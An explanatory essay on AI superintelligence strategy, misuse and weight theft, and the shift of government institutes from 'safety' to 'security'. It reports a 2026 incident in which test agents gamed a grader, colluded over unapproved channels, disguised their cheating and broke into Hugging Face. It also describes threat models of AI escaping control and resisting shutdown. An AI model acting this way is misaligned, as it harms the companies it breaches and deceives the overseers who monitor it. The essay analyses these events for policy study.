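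*Superintelligence Strategy* singles out an "intelligence recursion" as especially dangerous. In such a recursion, AI systems do AI research with no human involvement, each generation designing the next. The paper gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if they made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. The paper argues that a recursion at full speed would probably lead to a loss of control.

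"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes maintaining the standoff through agreements not to fortify datacenters, similar to the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses so that each remained open to attack. It also proposes building datacenters far from cities and letting rivals inspect them, perhaps with AI inspectors that report only whether a site is following the rules. The paper describes the standoff as a way to gain time, not as an arrangement that would last for decades.

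The other two parts of the strategy, nonproliferation and competitiveness, are more familiar. Under nonproliferation, governments would treat advanced chips somewhat like enriched uranium, licensing each sale, recording each resale and requiring chips that can report their location and disable themselves if smuggled. Companies would protect their models from theft and add safeguards against misuse. Competitiveness covers drones, AI in military command, immigration for AI scientists, legal rules for AI agents, and American chip factories in case a conflict cuts off the supply from Taiwan. Most of the debate has been about deterrence.

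### Whether the threat would work

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, support the nonproliferation and competitiveness parts of *Superintelligence Strategy* but doubt that superintelligence would let one country dominate the others. They estimate that China is only about six months behind the United States and think it could probably steal the leading models anyway. A defender of MAIM replied in the comments that if AI improving AI made research ten times faster, a six-month lead would amount to five years of ordinary progress. Whether the gap would be decisive therefore depends on how much AI speeds up research, which nobody could measure well at the time.

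**Detection.** A state has to see a dangerous project before it can stop one. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point to lax security at most laboratories and to the size and heat of large datacenters. Size and heat make the buildings easy to find, but the same building can serve a chatbot or run a recursion. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than the plan assumes. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers might hide projects underground or spread them over many sites. Rendall and colleagues note that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, so two states could each believe they were ahead.

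Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right, and inspections would help. But *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, points out that the proposal is circular. States are supposed to get inspections by threatening sabotage if a rival crosses some line, yet without inspections they can't tell whether the rival has crossed it. To avoid this, states would have to threaten something other than the hidden project, which starts to look like ordinary blackmail.

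In a nuclear war, each side would know whom to retaliate against. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that this would hold for attacks using AI, because an advanced system could imitate another country's methods. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM works by preemption, so it doesn't depend on retaliation. A company that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it will never learn who did it.

That answers the objection for the threat itself, but not for the escalation ladder, which is meant to communicate. Hendrycks and colleagues favor covert sabotage partly because training runs already fail unpredictably, which helps hide an attack. If engineers mistake the sabotage for a bug, they will fix it and carry on, and their government will never learn that China objected. If they discover the sabotage but blame the wrong country, the ladder could lead to war with an uninvolved country.

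**Credible threats.** A threat is credible only if the state making it has the ability and the will to carry it out. MIRI questions whether states have the ability to carry out threats of sabotage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. If someone corrupts an AI model, its developers can go back to an earlier saved copy. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, but both projects continued at a slower pace.

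Delaying a superintelligence project may not deter the state pursuing it. Suppose superintelligence is worth 1,000 units to a state and the project costs 50. If sabotage cuts the chance of success from 80 to 40 percent, going ahead is still worth 350 on average (0.4 × 1,000 − 50). Sabotage alone would deter this state only if it pushed the chance of success below 5 percent. At 40 percent, a rival would also have to threaten more than 350 units of harm to something else, such as the power grid. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment, and MIRI considers it far more likely to lead to war than denying the other side success.

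The calculation changes if leaders take seriously the idea of superintelligence as an actor. Suppose they think a finished system would have a one in four chance of escaping control, and they count that outcome as a loss of 3,000. Finishing the system then has an expected value of zero (0.75 × 1,000 − 0.25 × 3,000), and they would not build it even if nobody threatened them. Persuading a rival that superintelligence is dangerous to its owner might therefore do more to stop the rival from building it than threatening the rival's datacenters.

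*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), from RAND, makes the related criticism that a state loses its program whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked, so it may as well continue and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even when it fails to stop a project, because the rival has to spend money on protection, has a reason to avoid the riskiest methods, and reveals its intentions if it refuses to talk. This is plausible, but it is a more modest claim than that MAIM would create a standoff as stable as MAD.

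Both sides of the debate about resolve cite the same American policy. The United States has suggested that it might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja take this as proof that a vague threat can work, since no rival has taken down the American power grid. But Wildeford and Delaney argue that the policy might also deter China from attacking an American datacenter. Their argument does more to weaken the case for MAIM, because its escalation ladder includes open cyberattacks on datacenters and power plants.

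The dispute is partly about what counts as aggression. Training a large model is a normal business activity today and bombing a datacenter is not, so Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja say the description better fits a bid for total dominance. They expect norms to change as officials come to understand superintelligence, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, points out that waiting for this change is a problem because MAIM can't restrain the leaders who matter until they believe in it. It also predicts that any such standoff would be temporary, as better chips and algorithms change what a project needs.

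**Red lines.** Nuclear powers know that a missile launch crosses a line. Hendrycks has proposed an equivalent line for AI at "the recursion," when thousands of AIs do fully automated research. MIRI thinks this is about the latest point at which anyone could react. It also expects "salami slicing," in which automation advances so gradually that no single step seems to justify an attack. For example, if AI does 60 percent of a laboratory's research this year and 90 percent next year, it is hard to say when a rival such as China should act.

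Hendrycks and Khoja say that, by most projections, a recursion would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks it could take days or weeks. If a government needs three months to notice a recursion and decide what to do, the other side would make two and a half years of progress in the meantime with a tenfold speedup, or 25 years with a hundredfold speedup.

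Hendrycks and Khoja argue that red lines don't have to be precise. They note that courts work with words like "reasonable," and say governments could use talks to clarify over time what they would not tolerate. But courts have judges to decide what "reasonable" means, and the judges do so after the event. MIRI would rather draw the line earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large numbers, because inspectors could detect that more easily. This would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI. Safety researchers have raised the idea before. In *Time* magazine in 2023, Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

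MAIM's requirements are also in tension with one another. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that the leading projects would need enough security to keep their models from terrorists, but little enough that rival governments could still monitor and sabotage the projects. It is doubtful that anyone could keep security at that level for long, especially as AI improves both hacking and defense.

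In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to remove the vulnerability by making its AI industry resilient enough to ride out an attack, so that a rival would gain less by launching one.

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes a mix of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threatening preventive war. These proposals are hard to combine with MAIM. A datacenter that can survive an attack reassures its owner, but under MAIM it looks to rivals like preparation for a bid for dominance.

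### RAND's five problems

*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) gave the Senate a way to consider superintelligence both as a weapon and as an actor. Mitre delivered this testimony in March 2025 to the cybersecurity panel of the Armed Services Committee, drawing on a paper he had written with his RAND colleague Joel Predd. He asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model that could supply the equivalent of a million top programmers at the touch of a button.

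| Problem | What might happen | Source of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | One state gains a sudden, decisive capability, such as a cyberattack that disables any reply in kind | A rival state |
| Systemic shifts | AI changes what makes a country strong, and some countries adapt better | Rivals that adopt AI well |
| Empowered nonexperts | AI acts as a "malicious mentor" to people who want dangerous weapons | Terrorists and criminals |
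| Artificial entities | An AI acts on its own and resists being turned off | The AI |
| Instability | States act on fears about who is ahead | The race itself |

Superintelligence is a weapon in the first problem and an actor in the fourth. Mitre describes the fourth much as an alignment researcher would, including a system whose goals give it a reason to resist shutdown. He also points out that countries that adopt a technology well have historically done better than those that invent it, which weakens the case for treating AGI as a race to build it first.

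Mitre offered the five problems as a checklist for the next defense strategy. A checklist makes it harder to forget a problem, but it gives no guidance for when solving one makes another worse. For example, rushing to get a wonder weapon first leaves less time to make sure it is not an artificial entity, and it frightens rivals. He did not rank the problems or estimate their probabilities, so a senator could agree with every item and still vote for either more speed or more caution.

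RAND has since put the fourth problem to players in an exercise called "Robot Insurgency." *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs, in which the players acted as the president's top security advisers and had to recommend a response. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) later tried to turn a polarized argument into work on specific strategies in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*.

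### How officials have responded

Four months after chairing the hearing at which Mitre spoke, Mike Rounds introduced a bill in the U.S. Congress (2025) to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon. The proposal became law in December as Section 1535 of the FY2026 NDAA, the annual defense authorization act. By then the committee was called the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee" and its subject was "advanced artificial intelligence capabilities," which still included AGI. According to Lawfare, the committee is to forecast how AI will develop, assess where adversaries are heading, analyze threats and write policies to reduce the risks.

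DefenseScoop (2025) reported that "top brass" would fill the committee, so it could be influential. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, who analyzed the law's many AI provisions, consider the committee among the most notable. Many of the other provisions aim to speed up AI adoption. The secretary had until April 1, 2026, to establish the committee. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline or what the committee has done since.

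Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has been more forthcoming. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had just left Anthropic, wrote that AI insiders believed the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade." His post, which drew more than 150 million views, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing toward superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher’s AI Warning* (2026) reports that Michael responded on September 10 at a defense industry conference. "It's easy to get caught up in this sort of doom loop," he said, and he attributed the reaction to fear of datacenters and of change.

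Michael thought that the free market, cooperation across the industry and work with the government could limit the harm AI might do. But Coxon's complaint was that competition had driven companies to take risks, so the market is an odd remedy for it. Michael also grouped extinction with mass unemployment as examples of the same fear, and in the reported remarks he did not say why a superintelligent system would stay under control.

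He had worried a great deal about control in his memo on Anthropic, where he warned that the company might alter its model in the middle of a war. He evidently finds it natural to suspect that a supplier has its own aims, but not that a model does. His remarks are also awkward for MAIM, which can restrain only governments whose leaders take superintelligence seriously.

The White House began using the word "superintelligence" later that month. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. That preference is close to Michael's position, although by issuing an order on superintelligence, the White House treated the subject as more than a doom loop.

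In *'I was seriously wrong'*, published by Defense One on November 19 under "Threats," Croxton (2026) wrote that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year, because AI was speeding up research and might create a runaway loop. The forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to treat the same runaway loop as a red line.

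## Misuse, theft and the shift from AI safety to AI security

Some officials find it easier to imagine a terrorist or a foreign spy with a powerful model than a superintelligence with its own aims. In 2025 the British and American governments both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI testing institutes, and much of their work on AI risk since then has focused on human enemies. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face fit this focus poorly because it was a security breach without a human attacker.

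### What "safety" and "security" mean

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes safety from security by whether the harm is intended. A safe AI system avoids causing unintended harm, even when its inputs, goals or training data are uncertain. A secure one withstands deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

A message that Alice sends to Bob illustrates the difference between safety and security. To guard against noise on the line, Alice adds a checksum, a short number that she computes from the message and Bob recomputes. A 32-bit checksum misses random garbling about once in 4 billion times. But an enemy who rewrites the message can also compute a matching checksum, so Bob won't detect the change. To prevent this, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

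Suppose one request in a million gets an AI model to give out dangerous instructions. Someone who sends 100 ordinary requests has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting them. An attacker whose software tries 3 million variations has about a 95 percent chance, and can post the successful request online for others to use.

In practice, people use both words more loosely. Lin and colleagues point out that the International AI Safety Report of 2025 counts preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes" as part of safety. The experts in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* agreed that AI security means protecting models from hacks, leaks and poisoned data, but they disagreed about safety. Some wanted it to mean only that a system works reliably, while others included deepfakes and biased decisions. National security officials often use "AI security" to mean protecting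 the country from people who use AI to harm it. In that sense, a terrorist planning an attack with a public chatbot is an AI security problem, even though the terrorist hasn't hacked anything.

Governments built their security institutions to deal with people who mean harm. Spies find out what an adversary wants, diplomats threaten retaliation, prosecutors bring charges, and classification keeps the defender's plans from the enemy. These methods do little about a misaligned model. Sanctions don't deter it, and the best evidence about its aims is usually in the records of the company that trained it, which may well be American. Secrecy can make the problem worse by keeping that evidence from outside researchers who might spot the fault. Defense departments do investigate accidents, and those investigations led to the Patriot rules, but the investigators rarely brief the president.

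Hugging Face reported the July intrusion into its systems to law enforcement before anyone knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. After OpenAI disclosed that its models were behind the breach, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent". That left the police with a reported crime but no obvious suspect, and it was unclear whether the company would withdraw its complaint.

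### Where the two communities agree

Officials tend to rank misuse as the top threat. They and safety researchers both fear that a model could help an amateur make a biological or chemical weapon, or carry out cyberattacks that used to require a skilled team. Both also want models tested for these abilities before release. Testers can give a model problems that only experts can solve, or compare novices who use the model on a difficult laboratory task with novices who don't.

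The defense contractor Scale AI published one such test, DualChem, in October 2026 in partnership with the American institute. The benchmark is meant to help government agencies judge how risky a model is in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Anthropic has worked with American nuclear officials on similar tests, since only people with clearances can tell whether an answer about nuclear weapons reveals classified information.

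These tests measure what a model can do on request, but alignment researchers also want to know what it does without being asked. A model could cheat on every task or be entirely obedient, regardless of how good it is at chemistry.

Both communities also want to stop the theft of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Defense writers fear that theft would give China, for free, a model that an American company spent billions of dollars developing. Safety researchers add that nobody can monitor or recall a stolen model, and that a country whose models are easy to steal has no lead that would give it time for safety work.

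A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief could copy it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. If the company limits traffic leaving the machines that hold the weights to one megabit per second, the same copy takes about three months, and somebody will probably notice. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had introduced limits of this kind. They would also slow down a model that tried to copy itself to an outside server.

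In a 2024 report, RAND researchers described 38 ways to steal an AI model's weights, from bribing employees to exploiting software flaws, and proposed five levels of protection. The highest is meant to stop the most capable states. Reaching it would slow a company's researchers, so companies racing each other have a reason to stop short of it.

### Distillation

A rival can get much of a model's ability without stealing its weights. In distillation, developers train a weaker model, the "student", on the outputs of a stronger one, the "teacher". They send the teacher many questions, record its answers and often its reasoning, and train the student to respond the same way. They need only an account with the company that runs the teacher, or several thousand accounts to avoid detection if the company watches for suspicious use.

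Elbaum (2026) explains in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* why defense writers regard this as a military loss. The Pentagon's most advanced systems depend on commercial models from companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so its advantage lasts only while those models are ahead. Washington has tried to protect the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips. But training a student model takes far less computing power than training a model from raw data, so distillation gets around much of the restriction. On one popular leaderboard, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent in 2026.

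Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Elbaum cites a 2023 Stanford experiment in which researchers reproduced a model's behavior for $600, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama. But the researchers spent the $600 training Llama to imitate an OpenAI model, on top of the $82,000 Meta had already spent, so the experiment shows that distillation can cheaply improve an existing model. The leaderboard ranks models by which answers users prefer, which differs from how well they would help run a war. Chinese laboratories also do original research, so distillation accounts for only part of the narrowing.

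Elbaum wants the Pentagon to place liaisons inside the leading AI companies. When the liaisons learn of a breakthrough, the company would give the military exclusive access for a while before releasing the model to the public. If a rival needs four months after public release to distill a model, and the Pentagon needs one month to put it to use, the Pentagon has a three-month advantage even without early access. If it gets the model three months before everyone else, the advantage grows to six months. But hospitals, power companies and outside researchers looking for faults in the model would also have to wait three more months for it, and for the hospitals and power companies it would be their best defensive tool.

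Safety researchers have found that a student model can pick up traits from its teacher that don't appear in its training data. In a 2025 experiment, a teacher trained to love owls produced lists of numbers, and a student trained on those lists also came to prefer owls. Misaligned behavior spread the same way. The effect appeared only when teacher and student had started from the same or nearly the same base model, so the finding has little bearing on a Chinese company copying an American rival, but it matters more for a military that distills its own small models from a large one.

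### The institutes lose the word "safety"

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park. Their main job was to test advanced models and develop better ways of testing them.

In February 2025, at the AI summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance argued that growth should come before safety regulation. Axios reported that the United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration, which called for "open," "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. Days later Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In June the US Commerce Department turned its own institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national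 security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| New name | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Dropped | Bias and freedom of speech as subjects | "Safety" and "fairness" as stated aims |
| Added | A team on criminal misuse, run with the Home Office | Comparing foreign models with American ones, and resisting foreign regulation |
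| Kept | Tests for chemical, biological and cyber misuse, and research on loss of control | Voluntary agreements with companies, and tests for chemical, biological and cyber misuse |

Kyle said that the British institute's work would not change, and this was largely true, except for its work on bias. The institute kept studying whether models could copy themselves or evade human oversight. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, which suggests that Britain was still interested in misaligned AI.

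The American institute changed direction more. In September 2025 it published a comparison of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models with American ones. It found that DeepSeek's models performed worse, and that agents built on the most secure of them were about 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions. These results are useful to buyers, but the institute is supposed to promote American AI, so it has an obvious interest in that conclusion. The chemistry benchmark shows that its earlier work on misuse also continued. By the time the benchmark was published, the institute's acronym had changed from CAISI to CAISSI.

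In August 2026, weeks after rogue agents had breached companies, the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The tests cover hacking ability, which the agents had already demonstrated, but it was harder to find out why they had used it.

### Securitization

Political scientists use the term "securitization" for the movement of an issue from ordinary politics into security. In the account that Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde published in 1998, someone with authority presents a problem as an urgent threat to the survival of something people value and asks for exceptional measures, such as secrecy or emergency powers. If the audience agrees, the issue has become a security issue. Their agreement doesn't show whether the threat is real, since people can fail to act on real threats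 and panic over imaginary ones.

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applied securitization theory to 25 American texts on AI by government bodies, technical organizations and the press. It identified two ways of talking about AI as a security matter. Texts that use the language of threat name an enemy and justify exceptional measures. Texts that use the language of risk describe conditions that might lead to harm and recommend precautions, usually through ordinary regulation.

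Different words seem to go with different remedies. "Risk" was about three times as common as "threat" across the 25 texts, but passages about regulation used "risk" 66 times, "threat" 7 times and "adversary" once. Passages about militarization used "adversary" 18 times and never used "catastrophic". With so few texts, a few long documents could account for much of the pattern, and collection ended before the second Trump administration.

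Safety researchers also securitize AI when they warn that it might cause human extinction and call for urgent action to protect humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call this "macrosecuritization" and find that it dominates the technical organizations' texts. This framing supports cooperation between countries because it presents everyone as under threat. When officials focus instead on protecting the United States, China can become part of the threat.

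American policy in 2026 fits the theory fairly well. In October President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" on AI, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The Commerce Department had already suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models that summer, which would be an extraordinary way to treat most commercial software. But the process is incomplete. In September, six AI companies signed an accord with the White House that included only voluntary promises of internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). A government that believed AI threatened the nation's survival would presumably ask for more than promises. The task force was also supposed to consult consumers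 and religious organizations, as is normal in ordinary politics.

### What safety researchers gained and lost

Security language has helped AI safety work gain access and funding. During 2025 the renamed institutes tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems and found flaws that the companies then fixed. The British institute kept its research on loss of control and found money for alignment, even though the government had stopped using the word "safety". LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that in September 2026 senators planned a closed briefing on AI's dangers with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

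It is hard to say how much of this came from the language. The models had also become more capable and had started breaking into companies, which would have attracted attention whatever the work was called. The best evidence comes from the British institute, where the government changed the name but much of the research stayed the same. This suggests that calling safety research "security" can protect it from politicians who dislike the word "safety".

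The clearest drawback has been secrecy. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not published the testing framework it finalized in August. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked for its release, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to get it. According to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and four colleagues complained about "opaque standards" for judging whether a model endangers national security. Outside researchers lack Warner's access to classified briefings and have little chance of learning what the standards are.

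Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the questions in a bioweapons test would spoil the test and might reveal dangerous information. But the government could publish who does the testing, what result counts as a failure and what happens after a failure without helping terrorists. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" when they could have evidence they can check.

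Critics also complain that security language encourages racing. Elbaum's proposal, for example, treats the public release of a model as a leak to the enemy. The same five senators warned that unpredictable restrictions might push customers toward Chinese models, according to CyberScoop. So people can cite rivalry with China to argue for or against restricting American models. But companies and officials were talking about a race long before the institutes changed their names, so the new names don't deserve much of the blame for racing.

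Concerns that don't involve an adversary have also received less attention. Chris Sestito, who runs an AI security company, feared in 2025 that politicians would treat safety as a form of censorship, although it also covers matters such as keeping nuclear secrets out of models. Bias was dropped first. Misalignment stayed on the agenda in Britain, but in the United States, concerns without an adversary have needed an incident to get attention.

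### A breach without an attacker

That incident happened in July 2026. OpenAI published its first public notice on July 21 under the label "Security", called the event a "security incident", and described Hugging Face as a partner in the response (OpenAI, 2026). By late August, the company blamed alignment problems as well as security problems.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four faults in the agents' behavior: they cheated to improve their scores, kept going on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated through unapproved channels, and adopted goals from one another. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the break-in. Most agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating but wrongly believed that the grader would reject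 it, so breaking into Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

METR and Redwood Research, another organization that studies dangerous AI behavior, investigated separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone helped each other cheat, and that 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test was scored so they could trick or tamper with the scoring. They tried to disguise their cheating in the records, but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. According to OpenAI, some agents recognized that the attack was wrong and refused to take part.

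The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but their agreement with the company covered only the agents' behavior. They did not examine the safeguards, the full extent of the damage or OpenAI's planned fixes, and nearly all their data came from one week. In a September statement, Texas congressman Greg Casar said he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope" and that OpenAI had still not released the logs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

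OpenAI's findings about its safeguards support both readings of the event. The company already monitored its models' written reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these tests. It later found that the monitoring system it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In later trials, the settings OpenAI uses for ordinary ChatGPT customers reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. A security engineer could conclude that the company should have used its existing protections, while an alignment researcher could point out that the models had this tendency to begin with, and that if just one agent in a hundred still had it, a group of 1,200 would include 12 such agents.

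Lin and colleagues' definitions don't settle whether this was a safety failure or a security failure. It was a safety failure at OpenAI, because the company's system caused harm that nobody there intended, and a security failure at Hugging Face, because an intruder deliberately exploited weaknesses in its systems. Lin and colleagues' examples of adversaries are all human: hackers, criminals, states and insiders.

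Defense and security outlets focused mostly on Hugging Face's side of the break-in. "An agent's just a fast hacker at the end of the day, right?" a security executive told DiMolfetta. His interviewees largely rejected the idea that the government's existing security methods were obsolete, since the agents had stolen credentials and moved between connected systems, as human hackers do. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency who sits on OpenAI's board, wanted to know how the defense could catch up. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) warned of the danger to utilities, banks and hospitals. An essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, called the break-in a "normal accident", a sociologist's term for the failures that complicated, tightly connected systems eventually produce. It also repeated a commentator's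 fear that malicious people would soon deploy swarms of agents on purpose.

Cory Ondrejka, a former Navy officer, saw a problem with defenders' access to AI. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyze the attack with commercial American models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff switched to a Chinese model that they could run themselves, and with AI's help they reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Ondrejka wants verified defenders to get full-strength models, with everything they do logged, though he concedes that an intruder could steal a defender's credentials. He also wants a government range for testing AI. He discloses that his company, which sells planning software to the military, has a commercial interest in both proposals.

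**Members of Congress** described the incidents in different ways. The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI how it secured its test environments, in a letter published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). They worried that agents could overcome guardrails and that guardrails could hinder defenders. In August, a letter from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) said these were "no ordinary cybersecurity incidents" and might have serious implications for national security. Five Democratic senators cited the break-in as a reason for more federal oversight in a letter that also warned of "malicious cyber activity" and "foreign intelligence operations", according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*.

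Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, came closest to the safety researchers' framing. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he called OpenAI's decisions "reckless" and used warnings about existential risk to support his inquiry. The title of his September 30 hearing, "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks," combined the vocabularies of both communities. Hawley proposed that developers pay for the damage their systems cause: "if you break it, you pay for it." *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) also describes senators disagreeing about whether slowing AI down would give China the lead.

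Safety researchers wanted to know why the agents had done it. According to The Decoder, METR proposed that AI companies log all such incidents and that independent researchers investigate the worst, including the agents' "motives" and how training had produced those motives. Helen Toner called the break-in the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and carried out, and wrote in Fortune that developers had long expected something like it.

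| Proposal | Who made it | What it might have changed in July |
|---|---|---|
| Better basic defenses | Security experts | The agents might not have got far inside Hugging Face |
| Full-strength models for verified defenders | Ondrejka | A quicker investigation of the same break-in |
| Liability for damage | Hawley | OpenAI would have had more reason to switch on its monitors |
| Logging and independent investigation | METR | Someone might have followed up the first warning signs in May |

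Of the four proposals, only METR's is aimed at what the agents are inclined to do. It would work slowly, and only if companies reported incidents honestly. Liability has the advantage that a court could apply it without first deciding whether the break-in was a failure of safety or of security.

OpenAI's response combined safety and security measures. It paused some training, isolated its test systems more strictly, and required monitoring of its most capable models during tests. It also began training models to stop and say so when a task is impossible. According to Otto, OpenAI's technical report advised other organizations to stop assuming that a sophisticated cyberattack needs continuous human direction.

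### The cryptography warning of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement on how they had handled a discovery that fitted the security institutions much better (Anthropic, 2026). They said that each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered mathematical flaws in some of the encryption methods that internet security relies on. The flaws do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

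The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also brought forward their own adoption of the newer standards to the first half of 2027.

*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reconstructs the confusing order in which the public heard about it. On Monday, November 30, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on some of the newer standards. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical, and the companies later said it was unrelated. On Wednesday, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged everyone to upgrade their encryption quickly, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The same day, the NSA and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat." Cryptocurrencies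 plunged, and even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was. By Saturday, an American official was telling people they did not need to hoard food.

In computer security, it is normal to warn the people who can fix a flaw before telling everyone else. A full public account would have given attackers the method while most of the internet was still vulnerable. The companies also argued that laboratories outside the United States do research too, so staying silent would not have kept the weaknesses hidden for long.

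The drawback is that the National Security Agency both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, so it may have conflicting interests when a flaw affects everyone. In the 1970s, IBM researchers discovered a powerful method of attacking ciphers. They kept it secret after talking to the agency, and academics published the same method only around 1990. IBM had used it to strengthen the American encryption standard of the time, but designers of other ciphers went without it for more than 15 years. There is no sign that the agency tried to delay the 2026 warning, and its public call to upgrade suggests it did not. But outsiders cannot check the companies' assurances while the methods stay secret.

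The White House circulated the joint statement with one from Clayton, who praised cooperation between the companies and the government. The companies had known whom to call, and the government had a replacement standard ready to recommend. A laboratory that found an unreleased model was hiding its aims could also call Clayton's task force, but the government would have no tested alternative to offer.

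## What surveys show about each community's estimates of risk

Emil Michael and Jay Clayton speak for the government, so their public remarks are weak evidence of what national security practitioners privately expect from AI. Pollsters have asked AI researchers about AI's dangers since 2016, but apparently nobody published a comparable survey of security practitioners until September 2026. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who led that survey, said at the start of the project that security leaders and AI researchers "aren't speaking the same language" about risk, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project*.

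### Who answered

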